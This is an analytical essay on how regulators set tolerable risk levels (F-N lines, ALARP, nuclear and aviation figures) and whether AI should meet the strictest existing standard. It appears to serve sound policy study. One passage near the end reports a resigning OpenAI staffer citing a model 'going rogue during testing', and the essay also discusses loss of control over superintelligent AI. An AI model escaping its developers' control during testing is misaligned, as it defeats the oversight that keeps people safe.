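# Should AI Be Held to the Strictest Existing Risk Standard?

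## How safety regimes state the risk they will tolerate

Nuclear plants, airliners, railways, roads and chemical works all sometimes cause deaths, and no society that uses them expects the number to fall to zero. Governments decide, openly or by default, how much risk each activity may impose, and the limits vary widely between industries. Some people argue that regulators should hold artificial intelligence (AI) to the strictest of these limits because it could cause harm on a very large scale. Others reply that the strictest limit is no better justified than the rest, or that AI needs its own standard.

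Risk, in this literature, combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Risk tolerance is the level of risk that a society or a regulator is willing to bear from an activity. *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), published by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. Under its definitions, people tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it and will reduce it when possible, and they accept a risk when they are content to leave it as it is.

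A regulator can set a risk tolerance as a limit, which an operator may not exceed, or as a goal, which an operator should aim for but can miss without automatically having to stop the activity. Many regulators set two levels, one above which the risk is unacceptable and a much lower one below which they stop pressing for improvement. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the money, time or trouble needed for the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add. This rule is called "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) traces it to a 1974 British statute on health and safety at work.

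### Individual risk, societal risk and the F-N line

Individual risk is the yearly chance that an activity kills one particular person. That person is usually hypothetical. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), for example, imagines a member of the public who lives on the site boundary, or whose habits bring the highest exposure to radiation. Societal risk is the yearly chance that a single accident kills many people.

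Two sites can pose the same risk to an individual but different risks to society as a whole. Suppose one plant stands in a desert with two neighbours and another stands beside a city. Each might expose its nearest neighbour to a one-in-a-million chance of death a year, yet only the second could kill thousands of people at once. Public reaction also depends on whether deaths happen together or separately. *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), which Sandia National Laboratories prepared for the US Federal Railroad Administration, gives the example that the public regards one crash that kills ten people as worse than ten crashes that kill one person each.

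Regulators often control societal risk using a graph with a number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, F, on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. An F-N line gives the highest tolerated frequency for every size of accident, and its slope shows how fast that frequency falls as accidents grow. On a line with a slope of −1, F equals a constant divided by N, while a slope of −2 means F equals a constant divided by N squared.

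The Sandia report recommends a line of the first kind for rail shipments of hazardous materials, with an upper limit of 10⁻³/N a year. Koessler and her co-authors cite a Dutch nuclear line of the second kind, which works out to 10⁻³/N² for accidents that kill ten or more people. Both lines have the same constant, so they differ only in slope.

| Deaths in one accident | Slope −1 (10⁻³/N) | Slope −2 (10⁻³/N²) |
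|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a million a year | 1 in a billion a year |

Under the first line, an accident that kills a hundred times as many people must be a hundred times rarer, so frequency multiplied by deaths is one in a thousand in every row. Under the second, steeper line, it must be ten thousand times rarer, and the gap between the two lines widens tenfold with each row. A regulator who picks the steeper line treats one accident that kills a thousand people as worse than a thousand accidents that kill one person each.

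### Three standards and their units

ONR's targets for accidents at a nuclear site follow the two-level scheme. For a person off the site, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The Sandia report puts the yearly chance of dying in a road vehicle at 7.7 in 100,000, a little under ONR's upper figure. For accidents that would kill 100 people or more, immediately or eventually, the corresponding levels are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

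Most of these figures are policy guidance for inspectors. The law itself fixes certain radiation doses and imposes a duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which applies at every level, including below the lower figure. Even the British "limit", the upper figure, is closer to a very strong presumption than to an absolute ban. ONR prioritises sites above it and will consider shutting them down, but an operator may carry on if it can show that no reasonably practicable option would reduce the risk in the short term. Some old stores of radioactive material, for example, cannot be switched off.

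The American figure cited most often in arguments about AI comes from a 1986 policy statement by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on how safe reactors should be. It concerns large releases, accidents that put a large amount of radioactive material into the environment. The NRC's own history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, records the guideline that the mean estimated frequency of a large release should stay below one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The commissioners proposed this as a tentative goal for their staff to examine further, but they adopted two health objectives outright. Under these, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risks of accidental death and fatal cancer that its neighbours already face.

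The large-release guideline limits the frequency of events, without reference to deaths, and does not define how much material makes a release "large". ONR treats large-release frequency as equivalent to its target for accidents with 100 or more deaths. On that reading, the American figure falls between the two British levels. The comparison is loose, because the British targets cover a whole site and the American figure covers a single reactor.

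The best-known figure in aviation is one in a billion per flight-hour. It comes from a 1988 advisory circular of the US Federal Aviation Administration and applies to failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year and only just meets this figure has about a 3 in a million chance each year of suffering a given failure of this kind. For that aircraft, the figure is less strict than a limit of one in a million per year.

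The scope of a risk figure matters as much as its unit. American rules for rocket launches once set separate thresholds of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced them with a single threshold of 1 in 10,000 for all three hazards combined, which, as Koessler and colleagues point out, left the overall level about the same. The nuclear figures exclude deliberate attack. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk, and ONR judges security qualitatively, on the ground that an intelligent adversary's actions do not lend themselves to numerical estimates. Anyone who applies one of these nuclear figures to AI has to decide how to account for misuse, which is a large part of the concern about AI.

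### Where the numbers come from

Koessler and her co-authors looked at how regulators in aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight, shipping and hazardous materials handling decided how much risk to tolerate, and found three main methods. The first is to look at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving. The second is to copy the level used in another industry or country. The third is to derive a level by weighing the activity's costs and benefits.

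Regulators most commonly set their thresholds by copying other regulators. This may explain why so many share the same threshold for individual risk, one in a million a year, while their tolerances for societal risk vary far more, by a factor of 100,000 for accidents that kill a thousand people. For example, the Sandia team adapted the figures in its rail recommendation from a standard for siting liquefied natural gas plants. Few regulators seem to have worked systematically from costs and benefits. Shipping regulators are the notable exception, but even they took a key figure, the amount of benefit needed to outweigh one expected death, from aviation, which had good statistics and an excellent safety record. Agreement among regulators on a number is therefore weak evidence that the number is right, because they may have copied it from one another.

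An AI regulator could also adopt the two levels and the ALARP rule but set its own figures. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) observed in 1992 that regulators were increasingly applying its nuclear risk approach to other major industrial hazards, but not always with the same limits, since some hazards are arguably easier to accept than others.

Koessler and her co-authors suspect that AI may need the third method, although it is difficult, because AI's benefits may not resemble those of any other industry. The shipping approach would not transfer easily because it measures benefit by company revenue, which may leave out much of the value of a fundamental scientific advance.

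### What AI developers use instead

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. The promise allowed them to define these thresholds by what a model can do, by estimates of risk, or in other ways. Most chose capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop, such as the ability to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon.

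This was still the usual practice according to the review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026). Some developers will not release a model, or will stop developing it, once it crosses a threshold. Others set a series of thresholds, each of which requires further security and safety measures. Both kinds of threshold reflect whether harm is possible but often neglect how likely it is, which also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well prepared their targets are. Outsiders can learn from such a policy when the company intends to act, but not what chance of disaster it would still tolerate once its safeguards are in place.

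Many developers also assess marginal risk, the amount by which a model raises the danger over some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that they use different baselines, such as human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model or a competitor's. Relative standards are accepted in other fields. European transport regulation, for example, includes a principle, known by the French acronym GAMAB, that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. But AI has no fixed baseline, so if each company compares its new model with the riskiest one already on the market, every release can pass while the total risk rises.

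The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, goes further than what companies already do. It requires developers to apply criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail. But it allows them to express their estimates in numbers or in words such as "moderate" or "critical". The code's numerical example, as Ziosi and her co-authors report it, uses the placeholders "X-Y%" for probability and "X-Y EUR" for damage.

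Safety regimes also differ in who decides how much risk is acceptable. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compared AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. It found that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk in those four industries, while AI relies mainly on companies governing themselves.

The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises a discussion at the AI Action Summit between AI developers and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. Participants explained the lack of numbers by pointing out that the most advanced systems are new and constantly changing, that past incidents offer little data, and that a general-purpose system can cause harm in too many ways to estimate easily. Someone countered that nuclear power was also new when its thresholds were first discussed. The history supports this. In 1973, staff at the US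 nuclear regulator of the time suggested a ceiling of one serious accident per million reactor-years, two years before the first study that offered a method for estimating such a frequency. A limit can evidently be proposed before there is a way to check it, but until there is one, nobody can say whether a plant complies.

Koessler and her co-authors propose a compromise. Companies would decide what probability of harm is tolerable, use it to help set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. Ideally, regulators would set the tolerable probability instead, because they have more legitimacy to do so. Past practice suggests that they would look first to other industries, but those industries tolerate different levels of risk, so regulators would have to decide which industry's standard, if any, should apply to AI.

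## The case for holding AI to the strictest existing standard

Two arguments support starting AI at the strictest level found in other industries. The inconsistency argument is that society treats existing risks unequally, which shows that the laxer regimes protect people too little. The severity argument is that AI could do more harm than a nuclear reactor, so society should tolerate no more risk from AI than from a reactor. Supporters often conflate the two, but they rest on different premises, so an objection that refutes one may not refute the other.

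### The inconsistency argument

Stated in full, the inconsistency argument has seven steps:

1. Societies tolerate much more risk from some activities than from others that threaten comparable harm.
2. No relevant difference between the activities justifies the whole of this gap.
3. The strictest regimes show what a society demands when it attends properly to a catastrophic risk.
4. The lax regimes are the product of neglect or lobbying.
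5. The lax regimes therefore protect people too little.
6. A regulator who sets the first standard for a technology that could cause a catastrophe should start from a level that a society chose with care.
7. AI should therefore start at the strict end.

Steps 5 and 7 are conclusions, and the rest are premises. Steps 1 to 5 concern existing industries and make a case for levelling up, which means resolving an inconsistency by making the laxer regimes as strict as the strictest. Only steps 6 and 7 mention new technology, and someone could accept them and still think it too expensive to rebuild every old chemical works to nuclear standards.

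Regulators' tolerances for an accident that kills a thousand people differ by a factor of 100,000, which is good evidence of unequal treatment. Comparisons between reactors and roads are easier to attack, because drivers choose to drive and get much of the benefit themselves. A careful supporter would leave roads out and compare only the risks that industries impose on people who never agreed to them. The second premise also requires less than it may seem to, because even if differences in benefit justify making one limit a hundred times looser than another, a gap of 100,000 leaves a factor of a thousand unexplained.

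An inconsistency between standards shows by itself only that at least one of them is wrong. Premises 3 and 4 give the reason to think the lax one is wrong. Without them, someone could use the same inconsistency to argue for relaxing the stricter standards.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), two researchers at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, support premise 3 in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that the United States set its thresholds for safety-critical systems largely through broad deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. They take as their model Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later pioneered the analysis of technological risk. Starr held that in a democracy technologists should estimate the risk and leave society to decide how much of it to bear. Starr did his work on risk during an arms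 race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and Myers West see no excuse for weaker thresholds in today's rivalry with China.

Starr's own figures complicate this history. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper bound of about 1 death a year per 10,000 people, which he equated with the risks of routine living, and a design target of 1 in 100 million, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone. These were an engineer's proposals, and he based the upper bound on risks that people already ran. They are better evidence that someone thought hard about a dangerous technology than that a democratic public demanded these numbers. The upper bound is also 10,000 times the design target, so it is unclear which one represents what society wants.

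The same authors say that governments have not agreed on a risk tolerance for AI, and that people with a stake in selling it have filled the gap with tolerances of their own. They add that the industry's lobbying gives it more influence over American policy than science advisers normally have. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with everyone's lives, as Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*. Russell has also said that the head of one AI company expects no effective regulation until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. If that is right, regulation is lax because of inattention, and nobody has really decided to accept the risk.

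All of this evidence is about AI, but premise 4 is about the industries that already have lax standards. Lobbying over AI is little evidence of how the limits for chemical works or hazardous cargo were set. To show that those limits are too loose, a supporter needs either a history of each one or a general reason to expect societies to under-protect people from certain kinds of risk.

### A reason to expect under-protection

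Marc Lipsitch, Nicholas Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt offered a general reason in *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* (2017), which is not about AI. A statistical life is the life of someone whom a decision puts at risk but whom nobody can identify in advance. Statistical lives are predictable when a decision-maker can forecast the number of deaths fairly well, as with the design of a road network. They are unpredictable when the most likely outcome is that nobody dies, but there is a small chance that a great many people will. Research on dangerous pathogens puts unpredictable statistical lives at risk, since an escape from a laboratory could infect people who have no connection with the work.

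Suppose one safety measure prevents ten road deaths a year, and another removes a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a laboratory escape that would kill a million people. Each saves ten lives a year on average, and Lipsitch and his co-authors see no ethical reason to value the second measure less. But they expect decision-makers to spend less on it. Low probabilities are hard to estimate, and common methods tend to underestimate them. Institutions also have rational incentives to treat such risks as smaller than they are. A laboratory that will probably never have an accident has little to gain from preventing one, and if one happened, it could not pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

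A risk that looks negligible to each institution can still be large for society. If a thousand laboratories each run a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an escape, society should expect about one escape a year. On this view, the resulting under-protection is a market failure, which governments could correct through regulation or compulsory liability insurance.

This explains how a regime could become lax without anyone having judged the risk acceptable, which provides much of the support premise 4 lacked. The same incentives plainly apply to an AI company whose model could do more damage than the company is worth. The explanation also fits premise 3, since nuclear power is a rare case of an unlikely catastrophe that governments have studied closely. But the underlying principle is equal care for equal expected loss of life. It would justify tightening a neglected regime until it matched the care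 taken elsewhere, but not going on to the strictest existing standard if that standard already demands more care per expected death than other regimes do.

### Why a new technology might start strict

Even if the lax regimes are too lax, a regulator needs a reason to start a new one with the strictest standard. One practical reason is that a new industry can design for the standard from the beginning, while existing installations are hard to bring up to a new standard, as ONR found with old stores of radioactive material that nobody can switch off. This advantage shrinks as companies deploy AI more widely and other businesses come to depend on it.

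The other reason concerns the burden of proof. A regulator can use the strict level as an anchor, an existing standard from which to develop a new one, and relax it as evidence of safety accumulates, or start with a lax level and tighten it as accidents accumulate. Preferring the strict anchor assumes that too much strictness is the less harmful mistake. Because the strict level need not be permanent, the conclusion in step 7 is more modest than the slogan "regulate AI like nuclear power" suggests.

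The inconsistency argument requires only that AI could contribute to an accident of the size that strict regimes already cover, not that it threaten human extinction. AI could do so, for instance, by helping someone release a pathogen or by failing while in control of a power grid.

### The severity argument

The severity argument is shorter:

1. Society's tolerance for a serious reactor accident is no stricter than it should be.
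2. AI could do more harm than a reactor accident.
3. Other things being equal, the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability that society should tolerate.
4. Society's tolerance for an AI catastrophe should therefore be at least as low as its tolerance for a reactor accident.

The severity argument would be just as strong if every industry already followed the nuclear goal, because it does not depend on inconsistency, neglect or lobbying. It does assume that AI is more dangerous than a reactor, while the inconsistency argument assumes only comparable danger. Relevant differences between reactors and chemical works would weaken only the inconsistency argument. If an AI catastrophe is far-fetched, both arguments are weaker, but the severity argument is weakened more. Both also rely on the nuclear number as a guide, so both are weaker if that number is arbitrary.

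The severity argument can also explain why AI should meet the strictest standard. If AI could do more harm than any other regulated hazard, premise 3 applies to every comparison, and the tolerance for AI has to be no higher than the lowest tolerance for any of those hazards. But each comparison needs its own version of premise 1. Otherwise, a single needlessly severe rule for a minor hazard would lower the tolerance for AI as well.

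The argument also depends on the condition "other things being equal." If AI brings much greater benefits than nuclear power, society might reasonably accept more risk to get them. And the conclusion sets only a ceiling. How far below the reactor figure the limit for AI should be depends on something like the slope of an F-N line.

Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals the chance that it happens. ONR's upper limit for a person living near a nuclear site is 1 in 10,000 a year, roughly the average American's risk of dying in a car crash. A yearly chance of extinction above 1 in 10,000 would therefore exceed a fairly ordinary limit on individual risk for every person alive. Anyone who believes AI is that dangerous can object to it without appealing to the strictest standard. The choice between standards starts to matter if the yearly chance is below 1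 in 10,000.

### From a meltdown to extinction

Russell is the best-known person to derive a limit for AI from nuclear power, and he bases it on how much worse extinction would be than a meltdown. In Damian Whitworth's interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Russell reasons that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. According to The New World's *Germansplaining* column, he gave a different version at a conference in Munich, with a meltdown figure of 1 in a million a year.

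| | Whitworth interview | Munich, as reported in The New World |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable chance of a meltdown | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Acceptable chance of extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion a year | 1 in 100 million |
| How far AI exceeds the acceptable chance | 100,000 to a million times | 10 million times |
| Chance of extinction this implies | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10 |

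The meltdown figure differs by a factor of ten between the two versions, while the extinction figure is 1 in 100 million in both. That suggests the extinction figure reflects a rough judgement about how much worse extinction would be, rather than a fixed formula. The nuclear comparison is also rough, because the NRC's one-in-a-million guideline is for large releases of radiation, and a reactor core can melt without one if the containment building holds.

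Russell's two estimates of the gap differ even more, apparently because they use different units of time. The Munich version compares the risk that some AI executives acknowledge, about 1 in 10, with a limit of 1 in 100 million. But the executives are usually estimating the total chance of catastrophe, while a nuclear-style limit applies to each year. Spread over a century, a 10% chance is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is what the Whitworth version implies. On that reading, AI exceeds the yearly limit by a factor of about 100,000, and the Munich version's factor of 10 million is a hundred times too large. The gap would still be enormous if the executives' guesses are roughly right.

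The Munich version also contains a separate justification for the limit of 1 in 100 million, which Russell likened to the risk of extinction from an asteroid. By this reasoning, a technology should add no more to the danger of extinction than nature already does. Starr used natural hazards in a similar way in his design target for nuclear power, and the NRC's health objectives compare a plant's risks with those its neighbours already face. A limit justified this way would still hold even if the nuclear figures proved arbitrary.

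Russell argues for such a low number partly because superintelligent AI would have to remain safe indefinitely. He compares building it to putting the whole world on an untested aeroplane that takes off and never lands. Because yearly risks accumulate, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year becomes nearly 10% over a century, whereas a 1 in 100 million chance becomes about 1 in a million.

Russell would require developers to show, before deployment, that the risk of losing control is below the threshold. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. A system that might send people unwanted advertising would not have to meet the limit for extinction.

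### Compton's limit

A limit on extinction risk has at least one precedent. During the Manhattan Project, some scientists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. The physicist Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided he would abandon the work if the probability was higher than 3 in a million. He thought it better to risk Germany getting the bomb first. The figure comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of an interview with Compton, so it relies on his memory many years later.

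*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer, applies the strictest existing risk standard to AI. It is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, though contributors to the series speak only for themselves. The engineer starts with the risks that industries accept. In a well-run American refinery, the largest risk that managers routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of killing one person. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a single mission, and the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1%.

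The essay treats this variety as reasonable. Astronauts know the danger and think the mission worth it. A refinery that might poison nearby cities needs far stronger protection than one that might kill a worker on the site, and mature industries do not begin an operation unless they can guarantee the required level of safety. The essay thus makes the severity argument, but it conflicts with the second premise of the inconsistency argument, because the engineer thinks that consent and the size of the possible accident justify much of the difference between regimes.

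The engineer takes the probability of extinction from AI from a 2023 survey of AI experts, whose median answer was 5% or 10% depending on how the question was worded. Even 5% is more than 16,000 times Compton's limit. The essay warns that the survey figure covers the whole field rather than one project in one year, and that the comparison leaves out the benefits of AI and the value of future lives. But the engineer thinks the gap is too wide to be explained by a few questionable assumptions. In a mature industry, a credible risk of this size would stop operations at once.

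Compton's limit is also looser than Russell's in that it applied to a single question, whether a bomb would ignite the air, while Russell's applies every year. At 1 in 100 million a year, a society would take about 300 years to accumulate the total risk Compton was willing to take.

The engineer does not expect AI to meet even Compton's standard. By the essay's very rough estimate, an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of ten to a hundred, and heavy investment in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would cut it by another factor of ten. Together they would reduce a 5% risk to between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000, which is still at least 17 times Compton's limit. The engineer recommends both measures anyway. Used this way, the limit is a goal that shows how far the risk still has to fall, and missing it is no reason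 to reject a policy that helps.

Compton's example is better evidence of how one responsible scientist thought than of what a society demands. As the essay acknowledges, it also has a weakness as a model for AI: the physicists understood the laws involved and could calculate whether the atmosphere would ignite, but no comparable calculation exists for smarter-than-human AI.

### Established thresholds without extinction

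Like Russell and the ExxonMobil engineer, Khlaaf and Myers West want tighter limits than AI companies now observe, but for nearly opposite reasons. They call existential risk from AI "speculative". They argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations cite such risks, along with the race against China, to justify adopting AI quickly, and so help to weaken the thresholds that protect people from more ordinary failures. Their main concern is military AI, where a system that performs badly could select the wrong target or give an adversary a way into defence networks. They would therefore reject the form of the severity argument that Russell and the engineer use.

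Khlaaf and Myers West want AI to meet the established thresholds for whatever job it does, not the strictest standard everywhere. They deny that anyone can assess the safety of a system "in general". Aviation regulators, for example, certify a particular design of aircraft against requirements for its type. Khlaaf and Myers West illustrate thresholds with safety integrity levels, a scale for how reliably a protective system must work when something goes wrong. The lowest level allows it to fail between once in 10 and once in 100 occasions, and the highest between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000. A general-purpose model would have to meet a higher level in a demanding role than elsewhere.

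This position assumes less than either argument for the strictest standard. It assumes that existing thresholds are legitimate and that using AI for a task is no reason to relax the threshold for that task. Some people would instead judge AI by average human performance. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people, so matching the average human on a test does not show that a system is safe enough. Their approach is harder to apply to a danger without an established regime, such as loss of control over a superintelligent system. Its supporters can say what an AI targeting system must achieve, but they have no existing limit to apply to a risk they consider speculative.

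Khlaaf and Myers West also insist, more strictly than most, that the risk threshold be set before a system is assessed. Engineers traditionally use a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that a system meets a preset threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of using the term for exercises that produce their own targets, or that defend claims such as avoiding "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a number.

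### Nuclear practice without a nuclear number

The comparison with nuclear power reached a wider audience in October 2026, when David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic*. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wrote that the company had thrived by trial and error, but that this no longer worked as AI became more capable. He pointed to OpenAI's failure to stop a model from going rogue during testing. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and ensuring that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

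Robinson asked for layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that a single human error could not lead to disaster. Headlines presented this as a call for nuclear-style regulation, including *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026). However, he named no tolerable probability of disaster. *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* (Hürriyet Daily News) notes that he also cited aviation as a model, so he was not singling out the strictest industry. He based his argument partly on severity, and Walla's *עובד OpenAI לשעבר* (2026) reports his view that losing control of AI could do more harm than a reactor disaster.

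Practices and numbers are connected because redundancy is one of the main ways a plant achieves a low accident frequency. If three barriers each fail once in a hundred times, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million. If one fault can disable all three, the true figure could be close to one in a hundred. An AI company could therefore copy the layers of a nuclear plant and still be far less safe. It could also benefit considerably from those layers without being able to state the remaining probability of an accident, which makes Robinson's proposal easier to adopt than Russell's but harder to enforce.

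In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj draws a different lesson from the nuclear industry, which he says managed to regulate itself. He describes the largest AI companies as hostages of one another, since one reckless firm can push the rest to follow and a single disaster could discredit them all. He considers government regulation essential but thinks companies can act sooner by regulating themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West would object if self-regulation extended to choosing the risk tolerance, because the people who profit from the technology would then decide how many deaths are acceptable.

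## The case that the strictest standard is as arbitrary as the rest

Both arguments for the strictest standard assume that it is a good guide to how much risk a society should bear. Someone can think AI is very dangerous and still doubt this. There may be no single strictest rule, the ranking of rules changes with the unit of measurement, and the most extreme of several fallible judgements is likely to be mistaken. A more general doubt is whether any threshold for negligible risk has a principled basis.

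### Which standard is the strictest?

Sandia National Laboratories' survey for the Federal Railroad Administration gives formulas for six limits on accidents that kill many people. The table shows the highest yearly frequency each one allows.

| Regime | 10 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| British transport of dangerous goods | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hong Kong hazardous installations | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
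| American standard for liquefied natural gas plants | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Belgian hazardous installations | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Dutch fixed installations | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Swiss fixed installations and road tunnels | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

For 1,000 deaths, the British limit is 100,000 times looser than the Dutch and Swiss ones. Regimes with two levels also disagree about the lower one. Koessler and colleagues, who cite this survey, report that the acceptable frequency for 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, with the Swiss rules at the strict end. But the British formula in the survey gives 1 in 10 million rather than 1 in a million, so the lower levels probably differ by a factor of 10,000.

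The ranking also depends on the size of the accident. Belgium and Hong Kong have the same limit for accidents with 10 deaths, but Belgium's is a hundred times stricter for 1,000. Above 1,000 deaths, both ban accidents entirely, which moves Hong Kong from the lax half of the table to the strict extreme. A ban in effect requires a frequency of zero, which the Sandia team notes is hard to prove. The strictest existing rule for an accident with a million deaths is therefore a ban rather than a numerical limit from nuclear regulation.

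Nuclear regulators do not agree on a single number either. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises the latest survey by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, in which the figures for large radioactive releases differ by a factor of 100. The United States and Slovakia aim for less than 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, Canada for less than 1 in a million at new plants, and Swedish operators for less than 1 in 10 million. India has a limit of 1 in 10 million, but the limit covers only faults that start inside a plant running at full power. The figure is a goal in several countries and a limit in others. The Dutch regulator gives no number for new plants but requires operators to "practically eliminate" large early releases.

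The American figure in this survey is ten times looser than the 1986 guideline that people usually quote in arguments about AI, and it covers only releases that are both large and early. *Analysis of different quantitative safety goals for nuclear power plants* (Kim and Kim, 2018) explains that a 1993 paper for the NRC recommended that the agency stop trying to define a large release, because the guideline was more conservative than the agency's other safety goals.

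Canada and Finland do define a large release as one with more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, a radioactive material that can make land uninhabitable for a long time. Kim and Kim simulated a release of this size from a 1,400-megawatt plant in average Korean weather without rain. They found it would cause almost no deaths from acute radiation, and people in most of the surrounding area would not need to shelter or evacuate. The definition exists mainly to protect land and water. ONR's equivalent is an accident that causes 100 or more deaths, including deaths years later.

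If a society tolerates only one accident per million reactor-years even when the accident kills few people, the severity argument becomes stronger, because an AI disaster that killed millions would be much worse. But anyone who borrows that figure for AI can't treat it as a measure of how much risk of mass death society tolerates.

A defender of the nuclear standard can reply that the hundredfold spread is misleading because much of it comes from old plants, for which regulators often set looser figures. Every figure the survey lists specifically for large releases from new plants is 1 in a million, except Finland's, which is 1 in 2 million. AI is new, so new plants are arguably the right comparison. Gordon and colleagues describe a "strong convergence" on figures of about this size, but they also describe the figures as broadly consistent with international guidance, so the agreement may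 come from a common source rather than many separate judgements. The defender has also changed the claim from "AI should meet the strictest standard" to "AI should meet the usual standard for new reactors". The new claim is clearer, but the defender must give a separate reason for choosing reactors.

### How the unit changes the ranking

The aviation figure of one in a billion per flight-hour looks far stricter than the nuclear figure of one in a million per reactor-year. But it applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately. Suppose an airliner could suffer 100 such failures, each with exactly this probability, and flies 3,000 hours a year:

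10⁻⁹ per hour × 100 failures × 3,000 hours = 3 × 10⁻⁴ per year

Each aircraft then has a 3 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophic failure, which makes the aviation standard 300 times laxer per machine than the nuclear one.

The comparison changes again if risk is measured per person. On the same assumptions, the risk of a catastrophic failure is 1 in 10 million for each hour in the air. A passenger who flies four hours a year runs a yearly risk of 4 in 10 million, even if every such failure kills everyone on board. Gordon and colleagues put the NRC's health objective for accidental death at 5 in 10 million a year for someone who lives within a mile of a nuclear plant's boundary. Aviation's standard is therefore slightly stricter than nuclear power's for this passenger, but 20 times laxer for someone who flies a hundred hours a year.

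Regulators of hazardous cargo face the same problem with distance. The Dutch limit for transporting dangerous chemicals allows accidents with 10 or more deaths at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year for each kilometre of route. The Sandia team's recommended limit for American railways is also 1 in 10,000, but for the whole route. If every kilometre of a 100-kilometre route just met the Dutch limit, the total risk would be 100 times what the American recommendation allows. The Swiss limit in the table applies to each 100 metres of road tunnel, while the British one covers whole communities near roads, railways and ports, so part of the gap between them comes from how much activity each limit covers.

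Even "one in a million" can refer to very different risks. Many health agencies use it for the chance of developing cancer over a lifetime, which averages about 1.4 in 100 million a year over 70 years. A factory that exposed its neighbours to a one-in-a-million risk every year would expose them to about 70 times that risk.

With AI, the period over which risk is measured can determine whether a harm counts. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit companies' yearly planning, but they point out that someone could take several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help, so the harm would fall outside that period. A limit could also apply to each model, each company or the whole industry. If a thousand models each just met a limit of one in a million a year, and their risks were independent, the industry's risk would be about one in a thousand a year.

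The best reply is that some units are better than others. The Federal Railroad Administration survey recommends measuring risk over a whole route because, under a limit per kilometre, a long route could pass and a short one fail even if both had the same expected number of deaths. A company could also benefit from taking a longer route. The general principle is to measure the risk to the people exposed, however many machines or kilometres produce it. A regulator who follows this principle can convert existing standards to a common unit before comparing them.

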